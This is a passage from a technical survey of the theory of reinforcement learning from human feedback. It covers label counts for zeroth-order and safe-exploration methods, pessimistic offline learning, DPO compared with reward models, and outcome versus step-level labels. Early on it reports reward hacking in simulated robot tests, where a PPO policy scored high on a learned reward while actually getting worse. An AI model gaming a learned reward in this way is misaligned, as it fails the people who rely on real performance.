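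The practical results are much better than one would expect from these numbers. In tests with two simulated robots, each algorithm received one comparison of two trajectories per update, for about a thousand episodes. All the algorithms started from a policy that imitated expert data.

| Average final return | Half-cheetah, logistic curve | Half-cheetah, linear curve | Hopper, logistic curve | Hopper, linear curve |
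|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG and the reward model both assume the logistic curve, so the linear curve tests what happens when that assumption is wrong. ZPG lost more than 200 points on each robot, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50. The reward model did badly even with the logistic curve. The policy trained on it scored well on the learned reward but ended up worse than the starting policy, a failure known as reward hacking.

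These tests suit the methods without a reward model. The robots' movements are mostly deterministic, so one trajectory is a good indication of how well a policy performs. Learning the reward model, by contrast, meant fitting a network with more than 4,000 weights to roughly a thousand comparisons. The results show that a reward model can be the worse choice if labels are scarce and the reward has many parameters. The theoretical counts are also loose, since both ZPG and Sign-SZPO learned well from a tiny fraction of the judgements their guarantees require.

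### The price of human feedback when every policy must be safe

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) applies shifted policies to a harder problem. The learner maximises helpfulness, but every policy it runs during training, including the shifted policies it runs only to estimate a gradient, must meet one or more limits on harm.

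The benchmark comes from *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023), in which Ni and Kamgarpour solve a similar problem with explicit rewards, although they require safety only of the main sequence of policies. Both methods maximise

expected reward + η · Σ log(safety margin),

where a safety margin is the distance between the policy's expected safety score and the limit. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, which pushes the learner away from the limit.

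With explicit reward signals, the policy gradient method needs about 1/ε⁶ trajectories. With human feedback, Chen and colleagues get the same leading rate for trajectories, but they also need about 1/ε⁸ human judgements. At ε = 0.1, that is about a million trajectories and 100 million judgements.

Both numbers come mostly from estimating the safety margins. To get within ε of the best safe policy, η must be about as small as ε, and the safety margins may become equally small. The gradient divides by them, so the learner must estimate them to within about ε². This takes 1/ε⁴ trajectories per update, and there are about 1/ε² updates.

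People judge whether each trajectory is safe, and the learner estimates the trajectory's value from the share of positive answers. Because the preference curve is not a straight line, this estimate is biased, and averaging over more trajectories does not remove the bias. For example, if the true value is 2 on the logistic scale, an estimate from 100 answers is about 0.036 too high on average. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so keeping it below ε² takes about 1/ε² answers per trajectory, a factor that Chen and colleagues call the "price of human feedback".

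The factor of 100 holds only for extremely small ε or very few policy parameters. The full bounds are 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ trajectories and 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ judgements, where d is the number of policy parameters. At ε = 0.1, the second term of each bound exceeds the first with only three parameters. With eight parameters, the bounds are 52 million trajectories and 330 billion judgements, or about 6,300 judgements per trajectory. This number of trajectories is about 50 times the leading rate for explicit rewards.

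Chen and colleagues trained eight parameters in an experiment with a language model. The model's helpfulness score improved from 2.39 to 2.74, and none of its policies broke the safety limit in their estimates. A competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its policies broke the limit. Assuming a single safety limit, a full run of 300 updates with their settings takes about 157 million judgements. The judgements were all simulated, with probabilities based on the scores of existing reward and cost models.

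### What a reusable reward model saves and what it risks

A reward model saves labels because T policy updates share one set of them. In the experiment from the slides, PG-RLHF used 125,000 comparisons at T = 200. Collecting 2,500 new comparisons before each policy update would have required 25 million. In practice, the saving is smaller if a single update needs fewer labels than training a reward model does, as in the robot tests.

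Reuse might reduce the number of labels even more in the safe exploration problem. If suitable features were known, learning a safety score to within ε² would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels, by the same reasoning as for REGIME. At ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels instead of 100 million, ignoring factors for the number of features and the slope of the preference curve. Chen and colleagues do not make this calculation, and using fewer labels in this way would weaken their guarantee. A safety model that misses one kind of harm would keep rating policies that cause it as safe, whereas people who judge the trajectories of each new policy might notice the harm.

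The same risk exists for the main reward. An error in a fixed reward estimate biases all T updates in the same direction, whereas random errors in fresh judgements tend to cancel over many updates. PG-RLHF limits this bias by collecting new labels in every phase on data from the policies it has just trained but, as with REGIME, these labels cannot add a missing feature.

In the robot tests, the reward model's scores kept rising while the policy got worse. Checking for this failure takes far fewer labels than training without a reward model. A hundred new comparisons between the latest policy and the starting one would estimate the win rate with a standard error of about five percentage points, enough to reveal a clear decline.

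## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Checking a trained policy with a hundred new comparisons requires people to still be available to make them. Training for early chat models was closer to a setting where a company collects prompts, responses and human judgements once and engineers train on that dataset. The learner then cannot fill gaps in its data, so which responses people compared can matter more than how many comparisons they made.

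### What the comparisons determine

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse learning from a fixed set of comparisons for single decisions. Each of n records contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice, which follows the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, the features could be the numbers that a pre-trained network computes just before its last layer. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood and then picks, for each prompt, the response with the highest fitted reward.

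The fit itself works well. For a typical pair in the dataset, the error in the fitted reward difference is at most about

√(d/n)/α,

where α is again the smallest slope of the preference curve. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and a reward range of R = 1, that is about 0.16, ignoring constants. (The lemma computes α for half the possible reward range, but its proof uses the full range, as here.)

The proof compares how well the fitted weights and the true weights fit people's answers. If the fitted weights have a typical error of e on the compared pairs, the curvature of the likelihood lowers their average fit by at least αe², and chance patterns in the answers can raise it by at most about e·√(d/n). The fitted weights are the best-fitting ones, so they cannot fit worse than the true weights. This means αe² is at most about e·√(d/n), so e is at most about √(d/n)/α.

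The bound applies only to differences like those in the data. If very few comparisons involve a certain feature, the estimate of its weight can be badly wrong and still barely affect the average error.

### A policy that stays bad as the data grow

Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four responses. The true weights of the two features are −1 and 0.1. (A third weight only makes the weights sum to zero, as the theory requires, and affects none of the rewards.)

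| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first weight. Although C is better than B, B has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the assumed limit on the weights allows. For large n, the learner then picks A and loses 1.0 compared with D, the best response, as the last column shows.

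More comparisons of A with B make the fit look better but leave the policy equally bad. The typical error in the first weight, taken alone, falls from 0.075 with 1,000 comparisons to 0.0075 with 100,000.

The theorem states that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500. A direct calculation covers the remaining values. When the fitted first weight is positive, A scores higher than D and B higher than C, so the learner must pick A or B. In small datasets, a lopsided run of results between A and B can stop the weight from becoming positive after B beats C, but such a run has a probability of at most about two per cent. The expected loss is therefore above 0.26 for every n above 1.

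Ten comparisons of B with C instead of one would reduce the chance that B wins most of them to about three per cent. A few more labels on B and C would help more here than any number of further labels on A and B.

### Choosing by a low estimate

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism. The learner keeps every set of weights that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and rates each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. Comparisons reveal only differences, so it measures values relative to a reference point v. If φ(π) stands for the average features of a policy's responses and ŵ for the fitted weights, the low estimate is

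ŵ·(φ(π) − v) − b·Λ(π).

Here b is the error bound √(d/n)/α, up to a constant, and Λ(π) measures how poorly the data cover the direction from v to φ(π). In the notation used for REGIME, Λ(π) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x = φ(π) − v and Σ is now an average over the comparisons instead of a sum.

In the example, let v be the features of C, so C has a value of 0. D never appears in the data, but it differs from C in the same way as A differs from B, so it is well covered and Λ is about 1. For A and B, Λ is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in b, so the deduction never shrinks. As long as the true weights are among the plausible ones, the low estimate for A cannot exceed its true value of −0.9. The learner therefore picks C or D and loses at most 0.1. With a margin of two standard errors, the learner typically needs about 1,600 comparisons before the low estimate for D rises above 0 and it picks D over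 C.

The choice of v affects the guarantee. Suppose all responses in the data have the same value for their first feature. If v is zero, every policy seems badly covered because the comparisons give no information about the first weight, even though that weight cannot affect which response is chosen. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, which removes the problem.

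The proof splits the loss of the chosen policy π̂ into three parts. The first is the amount by which the low estimate for the best policy π\* falls short of its true value. The second is the difference between the low estimates for π\* and π̂, which cannot be positive because π̂ has the highest low estimate. The third is the amount by which the low estimate for π̂ exceeds its true value, and this cannot be positive either. Only the first part can cause a loss, so the data need to cover π\* but not the policy the learner ends up with. Without pessimism, the reward estimate has to be accurate for whichever policy the optimiser chooses, as the first section explained. With it, the loss is at most about Λ(π\*)·√(d/n)/α, which falls to ε once

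n = Λ(π\*)²·d/(α²ε²).

To see what coverage costs, suppose that only a share p of the comparisons involve the direction that separates π\* from v, and that the two responses differ by one unit there. Then Λ² is about 1/p. With d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the formula gives:

| Share of useful comparisons | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 260,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 million |
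| 0.1% | 26 million |

The first row matches REGIME's d²/(α²ε²) because REGIME spreads its questions about evenly over all ten directions. Learning from a fixed dataset can take fewer comparisons than that if the data happens to concentrate on good responses, and far more if it doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a better order than Λ√(d/n) on every problem with that coverage. Their proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, one of two responses is best, but only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first of these two. Each prompt then has about 6n/(dΛ²) useful comparisons, too few to detect a reward difference much smaller than Λ√(d/n). The upper and lower bounds agree in d, n and Λ, but because rewards in this construction have a small range, the lower bound does not show that the factor 1/α is necessary.

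In simulations of the four-response example, the fitted weights became more accurate on the compared pairs as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500. The policy based directly on those weights did not improve, but the loss of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero.

For neural reward models, nobody can compute the set of plausible weights exactly. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards also contains a term that more data does not remove. Engineers instead usually penalise the policy for moving away from the original model, which tends to keep it near responses that the data cover. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying this practice.

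### How much of the cost comes from comparisons

A fixed dataset of numerical ratings causes the same problem. Suppose one response has a reward of 0.5 and enough ratings for the learner to know this exactly, while another has a reward of 0 and a single rating with noise of variance 1. There is a 31 per cent chance that the single rating exceeds 0.5 and the learner picks the worse response. More ratings of the first response would not reduce the expected loss of 0.15. Offline learning from observed rewards therefore uses pessimism too, and Zhu and colleagues take their coverage condition from that literature.

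Learning from comparisons requires additional data when the preference curve is flat. In the upper bound, this increase is a factor of 1/α², which is again too high because the proof overstates the noise in people's answers.

In the four-response example, a learner that knows the reward function needs neither labels nor pessimism, because it can compute the four rewards and pick D.

### Ranking several responses at once

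People can also rank K responses to the same prompt instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best among the rest, and so on. At each stage, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to exp(reward). If three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the probability of choosing the best one first is 67 per cent and the probability of then ordering the other two correctly is 73 per cent, so people give the correct ranking 49 per cent of the time.

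The learner can fit the weights to the probability of the whole ranking, or split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues show that both methods find the true weights as the data grow. Their error bound is K² times larger for the whole-ranking method, but they attribute this to a loose proof, because standard theory shows that this method is more accurate with enough data. In their simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

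The table gives the number of independent comparisons, between random pairs of the same responses, that would carry as much information as one ranking. The paper does not calculate these numbers, but they are easy to calculate from its formulas when the responses have nearly equal rewards.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the full likelihood | Worth after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
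| 4 | 6 | 3.8 comparisons | 3.6 comparisons |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 comparisons | 10.8 comparisons |

The pairs from a ranking carry overlapping information, because ranking x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes only 6 to 12 per cent of its information, so whether to split matters little. Treating the pairs as independent labels is a bigger mistake. It overstates the information in a dataset of nine-way rankings by a factor of about three, and would also lead a learner to set its margin for pessimism too small by a factor of 1.8.

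Ranking can still save work, because people read only nine responses to rank nine, but 24 to make twelve separate comparisons. Human memory limits how many responses people can rank, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to order more than seven items.

### Training the policy on the comparisons directly

So far the learner has fitted a reward first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips this step. It starts from the usual objective for language models, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from a reference model μ. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response y a probability proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

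r(y) = β·log(π(y)/μ(y)) + a constant.

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of people's recorded choices. The policy also acts as the reward model, so DPO doesn't train a separate one.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the data needs of the two approaches. They assume that the reward is linear in d_R features and that the logarithm of the policy is linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. Leaving out coverage and α, they obtain these losses in true reward:

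| Source of loss | Reward model first | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| The KL penalty | At most βK, and avoidable by setting β to 0 | At most βK |
| Reward off by up to ε₀ even for the best linear fit | 2ε₀ | At most 2ε₀, and shrinks with β |

K is the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model. A smaller β reduces DPO's second loss but magnifies its first. The sum of the two is smallest at β = √(d_P/(Kn)), where it equals 2√(K·d_P/n). The losses of both approaches then shrink as 1/√n, and if the policy has ten times as many parameters as the reward, DPO needs about ten times as many comparisons as the other approach.

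DPO's guarantee requires policy features that can express everything the reward features can, so d_P is effectively never smaller than d_R. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to be largest in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

They also conclude that DPO does better when n is much larger than d, because d/n is then smaller than √(d/n). With d = 10 and β = 0.1, this would happen above 1,000 comparisons. But if both approaches use the same features and the same β, they fit the same model to the same data and end up with the same policy, apart from limits on the size of the weights. The faster rate must therefore come from the penalty, not from skipping the reward model. Their conclusion that reward learning does better when n is below d has no stronger support. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, and when n is below d, both bounds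 exceed 1 for any β up to 1, so neither rules out any loss.

Neither approach is pessimistic in this analysis. The coverage factors omitted from the table depend on the worst-covered direction, whereas Zhu and colleagues need coverage only for the best policy. In the four-response example, the factor for the worst-covered direction grows as √n and cancels the benefit of more data.

### When the reward or the policy class is too small

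In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first consider unlimited comparisons, so that only the limits of the models matter. In one of their examples, responses x and y have a reward of 1 and a third response, z, has a reward of 0, but the features of z lie exactly halfway between those of x and y.

A function that is linear in these features must rate z halfway between x and y. Comparisons with z push the ratings of x and y up equally, and comparisons between x and y pull those two ratings together. The best fit gives all three responses the same rating, even though z loses most of its comparisons with the other two.

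Who pays for this depends on which model has the limitation. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the values after subtracting the KL penalty are:

| Limited to these features | Reward model first | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Only the reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |

A policy that picks each response a third of the time has a value of 0.67. In the first row, the reward model correctly gives z a reward of 0, and the limited policy can still avoid z by concentrating on x or on y. DPO does not find this solution because it selects the policy whose implied rewards best match the answers. In the second row, the fitted reward is constant, so every policy scores the same under it, while DPO can represent the best policy and finds it.

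Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training a policy on a learned reward model does at least as well as DPO if only the policy class is too small to contain the best policy. DPO does at least as well if only the reward class is too small to contain the true reward. If both classes are too small, either method can do better, except that they perform equally well when the policy class implies exactly the same rewards as the reward class contains.

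*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the case in which the policy class cannot express the true reward. It finds that DPO can then reverse the order of preferences, lower the policy's reward and depend heavily on which pairs people compared. The paper's variant, AuxDPO, adds variables to the fit to bring the result closer to that of reward learning.

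A strong reference model can also cause trouble. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best policy under the KL penalty favours the responses that people prefer. Suppose the reference model produces the worse of two responses 90 per cent of the time, the better one has a reward that is 1 higher, and β is 1. The best policy under the penalty still produces the worse response 77 per cent of the time. DPO's training loss can then fall while the policy still favours responses that people rejected.

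It is unclear which limitation is more common in practice. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests that the reward model is weaker. Shi and colleagues nevertheless think the policy is more likely to fall short, because its task is harder. A reward model rates a finished text, but a policy that writes one token at a time must choose the first token in view of everything that might follow.

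### A simple reward behind a complicated policy

The same difference can make DPO need more comparisons even when both classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues show this with a two-token response. The reward for the first token depends on d features, but only k of the d weights are nonzero. The weights for the second token are known.

Reward learning can exploit this sparsity by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most of them to zero. DPO has to fit the first token's probability, which also depends on how good the second token is likely to be under the reference model. Shi and colleagues choose a reference model for which this dependence involves all d features, so the policy's weights are dense and the penalty no longer helps.

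They measure the average squared error in the reward difference over the compared pairs. For the reward model, it is at most about √(k·log d/n), while for DPO it is at least of order d/n. A search over all sets of k weights would reduce the reward model's error to k·log d/n, but such a search is usually too slow. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, and ignoring constants, the numbers of comparisons are:

| Target for the squared error | Reward model with penalty | Reward model with full search | DPO, at least |
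|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,500 | 350 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 350,000 | 3,500 | 100,000 |

The practical method's guarantee is better than DPO's lower bound only while n is below d²/(k·log d), or about 29,000 here. Above that, the theory no longer shows that fitting a reward first takes fewer labels, although the method may well do better than its guarantee.

The lower bound also assumes that DPO is given no information about the dense part of its weights. In this example, the learner could calculate that part from the reference model and the known second-token weights, and penalise only deviations from it. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives the rate √(k·log d/n) for a penalty of this kind. For long texts, the calculation would require averaging over all possible continuations, so ordinary DPO omits it. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to turn a learned reward into a policy, uses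 the separation only as motivation and warns that the separation depends on the reward and policy classes.

Shi and colleagues also tested the prediction on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a public safety dataset. For judgements of which response was better, and separately for judgements of which was safer, they trained the model once as a reward model and once with DPO. In both cases, the explicit reward model made better use of small samples than the reward implied by the DPO policy.

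## One judgement for a whole trajectory instead of a reward at every step

People who compare two responses, or two runs of a robot, judge each one as a whole. Their answer doesn't show how large the difference in reward is or which steps produced it. The bandit results showed how much more data a learner needs when it doesn't know the size of the difference. To isolate the effect of not knowing the steps, theorists give the learner one number per trajectory. This number is the outcome label from the first section, which on average equals the return.

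### Recovering step rewards from totals

A learner can infer the value of single steps from labels for whole trajectories if the trajectories overlap. If two runs of a robot differ only in that it took the stairs in one and the ramp in the other, and their exact returns are 7.2 with the stairs and 7.5 with the ramp, the ramp is worth 0.3 more. With many overlapping runs and noisy labels, the learner can look for the reward function whose total over each run best fits the labels.

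Ren and Xie build this idea into OPAC, an algorithm for a fixed dataset of n trajectories:

1. Start with a policy that picks all actions with equal probability.
2. Choose a reward function and a value function together. The rewards should add up to roughly the recorded labels, and the values should be consistent with these rewards and the recorded transitions. Among pairs that fit about equally well, prefer one that makes the current policy look poor compared with the actions in the data.
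3. Multiply the probability of each action by an exponential function of its estimated value, as in natural policy gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K policies. To use the result, draw one of them at random for each run.

The preference for low estimates in step 2 is a form of pessimism, so the data only have to cover the best policy. The coverage number C is the largest factor by which the best policy takes some action in some state, at a given step, more often than the data do. If K is at least n, the shortfall is at most about H²√(C/n), which falls to ε at

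n = H⁴C/ε² trajectories.

Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order H³/ε² for learners that see a reward after every step. Ignoring C and constants, H = 20 and ε = 1 give 160,000 trajectories with outcome labels, compared with 8,000 with step rewards.

Learning from one judgement per trajectory takes H times as many trajectories as learning from step rewards, but the same number of judgements. With 20 steps each, 8,000 trajectories contain 160,000 step rewards, and 160,000 trajectories judged as a whole also need 160,000 judgements. If people have to supply the rewards, the choice depends on whether they can judge 20 single steps faster than 20 whole trajectories, and on how expensive trajectories are to collect.

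### A chain in which only the labels are difficult

Ren and Xie also prove that order H⁴/ε² trajectories are necessary. Their hard problem is a chain of H states. In each state the learner picks one of two actions, and either one moves it to the next state. One action has a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner has to find the better action at every step. The data come from a policy that chooses at random, so C is 2. The label for a trajectory is either H or 0, with probabilities that make its average equal to the return.

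A short calculation, simpler than the formal proof, shows where H⁴ comes from. To find the better of two actions at step 7, the learner can compare the average labels of runs that took each action. The true averages differ by Δ. Since a label of H or 0 has a standard deviation of about H/2, the observed difference is off by about H/√n. If Δ is no larger than that, the learner chooses the wrong action at a sizeable fraction of the H steps, and each mistake adds Δ to the loss. The total loss can then reach the order of H × H/√n = H²/√n, so n must grow as H⁴ to keep the loss fixed.

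The chain has no transitions to learn and the data cover both actions equally well, so the labels are the only possible source of difficulty. Ren and Xie conclude that the extra factor of H is the price of compressing H rewards into one number. The same calculation with other kinds of feedback divides this price into two parts:

| What the learner sees on the chain | Trajectories needed | With H = 20 and ε = 1 |
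|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 after each step | H²/ε² | 400 |
| The sum of these rewards | H³/ε² | 8,000 |
| A single label of H or 0 | H⁴/ε² | 160,000 |

Adding up the rewards raises the number of trajectories needed by a factor of H, because the noise from the other 19 steps obscures the effect of each single step. Replacing the sum with an all-or-nothing verdict raises it by another factor of H, so on the chain, outcome labels need H² times as many trajectories as step rewards. (The general benchmark of H³/ε² for step rewards comes from problems with unknown transitions.) If the label were the exact return, about 21 different runs would be enough, since the learner could solve 21 linear equations for 21 unknowns. The amount of extra data that aggregation requires therefore depends heavily on how noisy the labels are.

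*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies a compromise in which the learner gets one label for each segment of a run. Suppose people divide each run on the chain into four segments of five steps and give each segment a label of 5 or 0. By the calculation above, the learner then needs 10,000 trajectories and 40,000 labels instead of 160,000 trajectories and 160,000 labels.

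The upper and lower bounds for outcome labels are further apart than they look, because the upper bound omits the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. This omission is usually harmless, but on the chain either action could be the better one at each step, so there are 2^H candidates and the logarithm is about 0.7H. Including it raises OPAC's guarantee on this problem to order H⁵/ε², although averaging the labels step by step needs only H⁴/ε². The lower bound does not show how the amount of data needed grows with C, because all the hard problems have C = 2.

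The averaging method's expected loss on the chain is at most about 0.17·H²/√n, so about 4,600 runs are enough for H = 20 and ε = 1. The constant in the lower bound is 1/1,024, which makes the bound uninformative at this accuracy.

### When people compare the totals

For comparisons of whole trajectories, Ren and Xie keep OPAC but fit the rewards by maximum likelihood. They write the Bradley–Terry model with a sensitivity γ, so that the chance of preferring one trajectory is σ(γ × difference in return). Leaving out a smaller term, their guarantee needs

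P·H⁴C/ε² comparisons, where P = 1 + (2/γ²)·(2 + exp(γH) + exp(−γH)).

They treat P as a constant of the preference model and conclude that the leading dependence on H stays the same. That is correct only for a fixed horizon, because P contains H. If γ stays the same while tasks get longer, P grows exponentially. If people become less sensitive in proportion, so that γH stays the same, P still grows as H². The smallest value of P for any γ is about 4.6·H², at γ = 2.4/H, so the full bound grows at least as H⁶. With H = 20, ε = 1 and C left out, it gives:

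| Sensitivity γ | Chance that a run with return 20 beats one with return 0 | P | Comparisons in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 970 million | 155 trillion |
| 0.12 | 92% | 1,800 | 290 million |
| 0.05 | 73% | 4,100 | 650 million |

Part of this growth seems to come from the algorithm. In step 2, preference-based OPAC gives the same weight to errors in fitting people's answers and to inconsistencies in the values, and as a result P multiplies the entire bound. With separate weights, the steps of the proof lead instead to about

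(H⁴ + (1 + γH)·H·P)·C/ε².

In the second row of the table, this is less than a million comparisons. The number again grows as H⁴ if γH stays the same, but it still grows exponentially with H if γ is fixed. The paper does not include this variant.

Ren and Xie prove no lower bound for comparisons, and on the chain, comparisons can be better than outcome labels. When Δ is small, random runs on the chain have nearly equal returns, so comparisons between them fall on the steep part of the curve. With γ = 1, on the order of H²/ε² comparisons are enough to find the better actions, which is about the number of trajectories needed with step rewards.

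### Tasks in which every step must succeed

So far the return has been a sum, but in some tasks a single mistake makes the whole attempt fail, just as one false step invalidates a proof. Ren and Xie model this with the same chain, except that one action at each step is right and the other wrong, and the label is 1 only if all H actions are right. The learner tries to maximise the chance of a label of 1. Ren and Xie prove that a learner with a fixed dataset of random runs may need on the order of 2^H trajectories.

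With H = 20, there are 1,048,576 sequences of actions, and only one earns a label of 1. A run of any other sequence gets a 0, which rules out only the sequence just tried and leaves the rest equally likely to be the right one. On average, a label provides about 0.00002 bits of information, whereas identifying the right sequence takes 20 bits. The chance of any success in 10,000 random runs is about one per cent. According to the theorem, an expected loss below 1/8 requires more than 262,144 trajectories.

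A learner that sees the reward of each step needs only one trajectory. Wherever the reward is 0, the other action is right.

Whether the amount of data needed is exponential depends on the policy that generates the data. If a policy picks the right action 90 per cent of the time at each of 20 steps, about 12 per cent of its runs succeed, and a single successful run shows the whole solution. Outcome labels for long reasoning tasks can therefore work well if the starting model is already capable and fail if it is only guessing.

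Many rules for combining step rewards fall between sums and all-or-nothing tasks. Ren and Xie give a polynomial guarantee for some of them, if the learner knows the rule and two quantities are moderate. The first quantity measures how similar the labels can be when the step rewards differ, and the second measures how much of that difference is lost when the algorithm computes values backwards from the end. The first is about ten million for all-success tasks on the chain with H = 20.

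The best policy can also be more complicated when the rule for judging a trajectory is not a sum over its steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* notes that a learner maximising the chance of a favourable verdict may have to consider earlier steps as well as the current state. In an exam with a pass mark, for instance, how much risk to take on the last question depends on the points scored so far.

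### Why coverage of single steps is enough for sums

In the chain with added rewards, the best policy also follows one sequence of actions that appears only once in a million random runs. Rewards fitted to the other runs are not obviously accurate for this one. If the proof relied on coverage of whole trajectories, the relevant number would be 2^20 instead of 2.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose the fitted reward at each of the 20 steps is 0.01 too high for the best action and 0.01 too low for the other. On a random run these errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.045 in the total. On the best run they add up to 0.2. The squared error is then 20 times larger than on a random run, a factor of H (the number of steps) and far less than a million.

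Errors at different steps could also cancel in the data and reappear under a new policy, but the Markov property limits the resulting error. Suppose trajectories can reach a state by route A or B and leave it by route X or Y, and the fitted total is within 0.1 of the truth for A–X, A–Y and B–X. The error for B–Y equals the error for B–X plus that for A–Y minus that for A–X, so it is at most 0.3, even if no run in the data combined B with Y. The same holds for any state that appears often in the data. States that appear rarely can cause larger errors, but a new policy visits them at most C times as often as they appear in the data.

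Jia and colleagues' lemma limits the average squared error of the total under a new policy to about H³C times the same error in the data. Yuan and colleagues later proved a related inequality with the factor HC, which Ren and Xie use for OPAC. On the chain with H = 20, these factors are 16,000 and 40.

Jia and colleagues use the lemma to turn any offline algorithm for step rewards into one for outcome labels. The learner fits a reward function to half of the data by least squares, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and runs the original algorithm on that second half. The extra loss is about H^1.5·√(C/n), again leaving out the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. C must now account for every policy the algorithm might choose, though a pessimistic version needs the data to cover only the best policy.

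They assume exact labels and returns between 0 and 1. Rescaled to returns between 0 and H, their bound becomes H⁵C/ε² trajectories. They conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step-by-step supervision, up to powers of H, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Ren and Xie's lower bound is consistent with this, because their additional factor is a power of H. For a 20-step task, though, that factor can mean 20 times as many trajectories, so a gap in practice may not be due to the algorithm.

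Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible return. They also apply it to DPO in environments with deterministic transitions, where earlier guarantees needed coverage of whole trajectories.

### Making step labels from outcomes

A learner can also produce its own step labels by returning to an intermediate state, trying an action, finishing the run several times with some policy μ, and averaging the outcomes. Jia and colleagues show that the label derived from these averages should be the action's advantage, which is the expected outcome after the action minus the expected outcome if μ had chosen the action instead. The advantages along a trajectory add up, on average, to the difference in value between the policy that produced the trajectory and μ, so maximising their sum leads to the best policy whichever μ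 the learner uses.

Using the expected outcome itself as the step reward can fail, because it counts later rewards more than once. Suppose action X earns nothing now and 0.6 at the next step, while action Y earns 0.7 now and nothing later. For X, the expected reward still to come is 0.6 at both steps, which adds up to 1.2. For Y, it is 0.7 and then 0, which adds up to 0.7. A learner that maximises this sum picks X, although Y earns more. If the step reward is the advantage instead, and μ chooses X and Y equally often, X gets −0.05 and Y gets +0.05, so the learner correctly picks Y.

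When outcomes are 0 or 1, estimating the average outcome for one such label to within about 0.1 takes 25 runs, so labelling every step of a 20-step solution takes 500. That is practical if a program can check the final answer, but much less so if people have to judge every run.

### Exploring with outcome labels

The theory of outcome labels began with learners that explore for themselves. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, adapted ordinary algorithms by using least squares to estimate the reward at each step from the total for each run. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, gave the learner only a label of good or bad for each run. They assume that a parametric model with unknown parameters generates the labels, and the average regret per run of their efficient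 algorithm shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the rewards have a simple form. In each round, its optimistic algorithm picks the reward function and value function that together give the highest predicted return while fitting the data well. It then runs the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for every h from 1 to H.

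Picking the two functions together is essential. In one of the paper's examples, the first step has the same reward whatever the learner does, and the second offers actions a and b:

| | First step | Action a | Action b | Total with a | Total with b |
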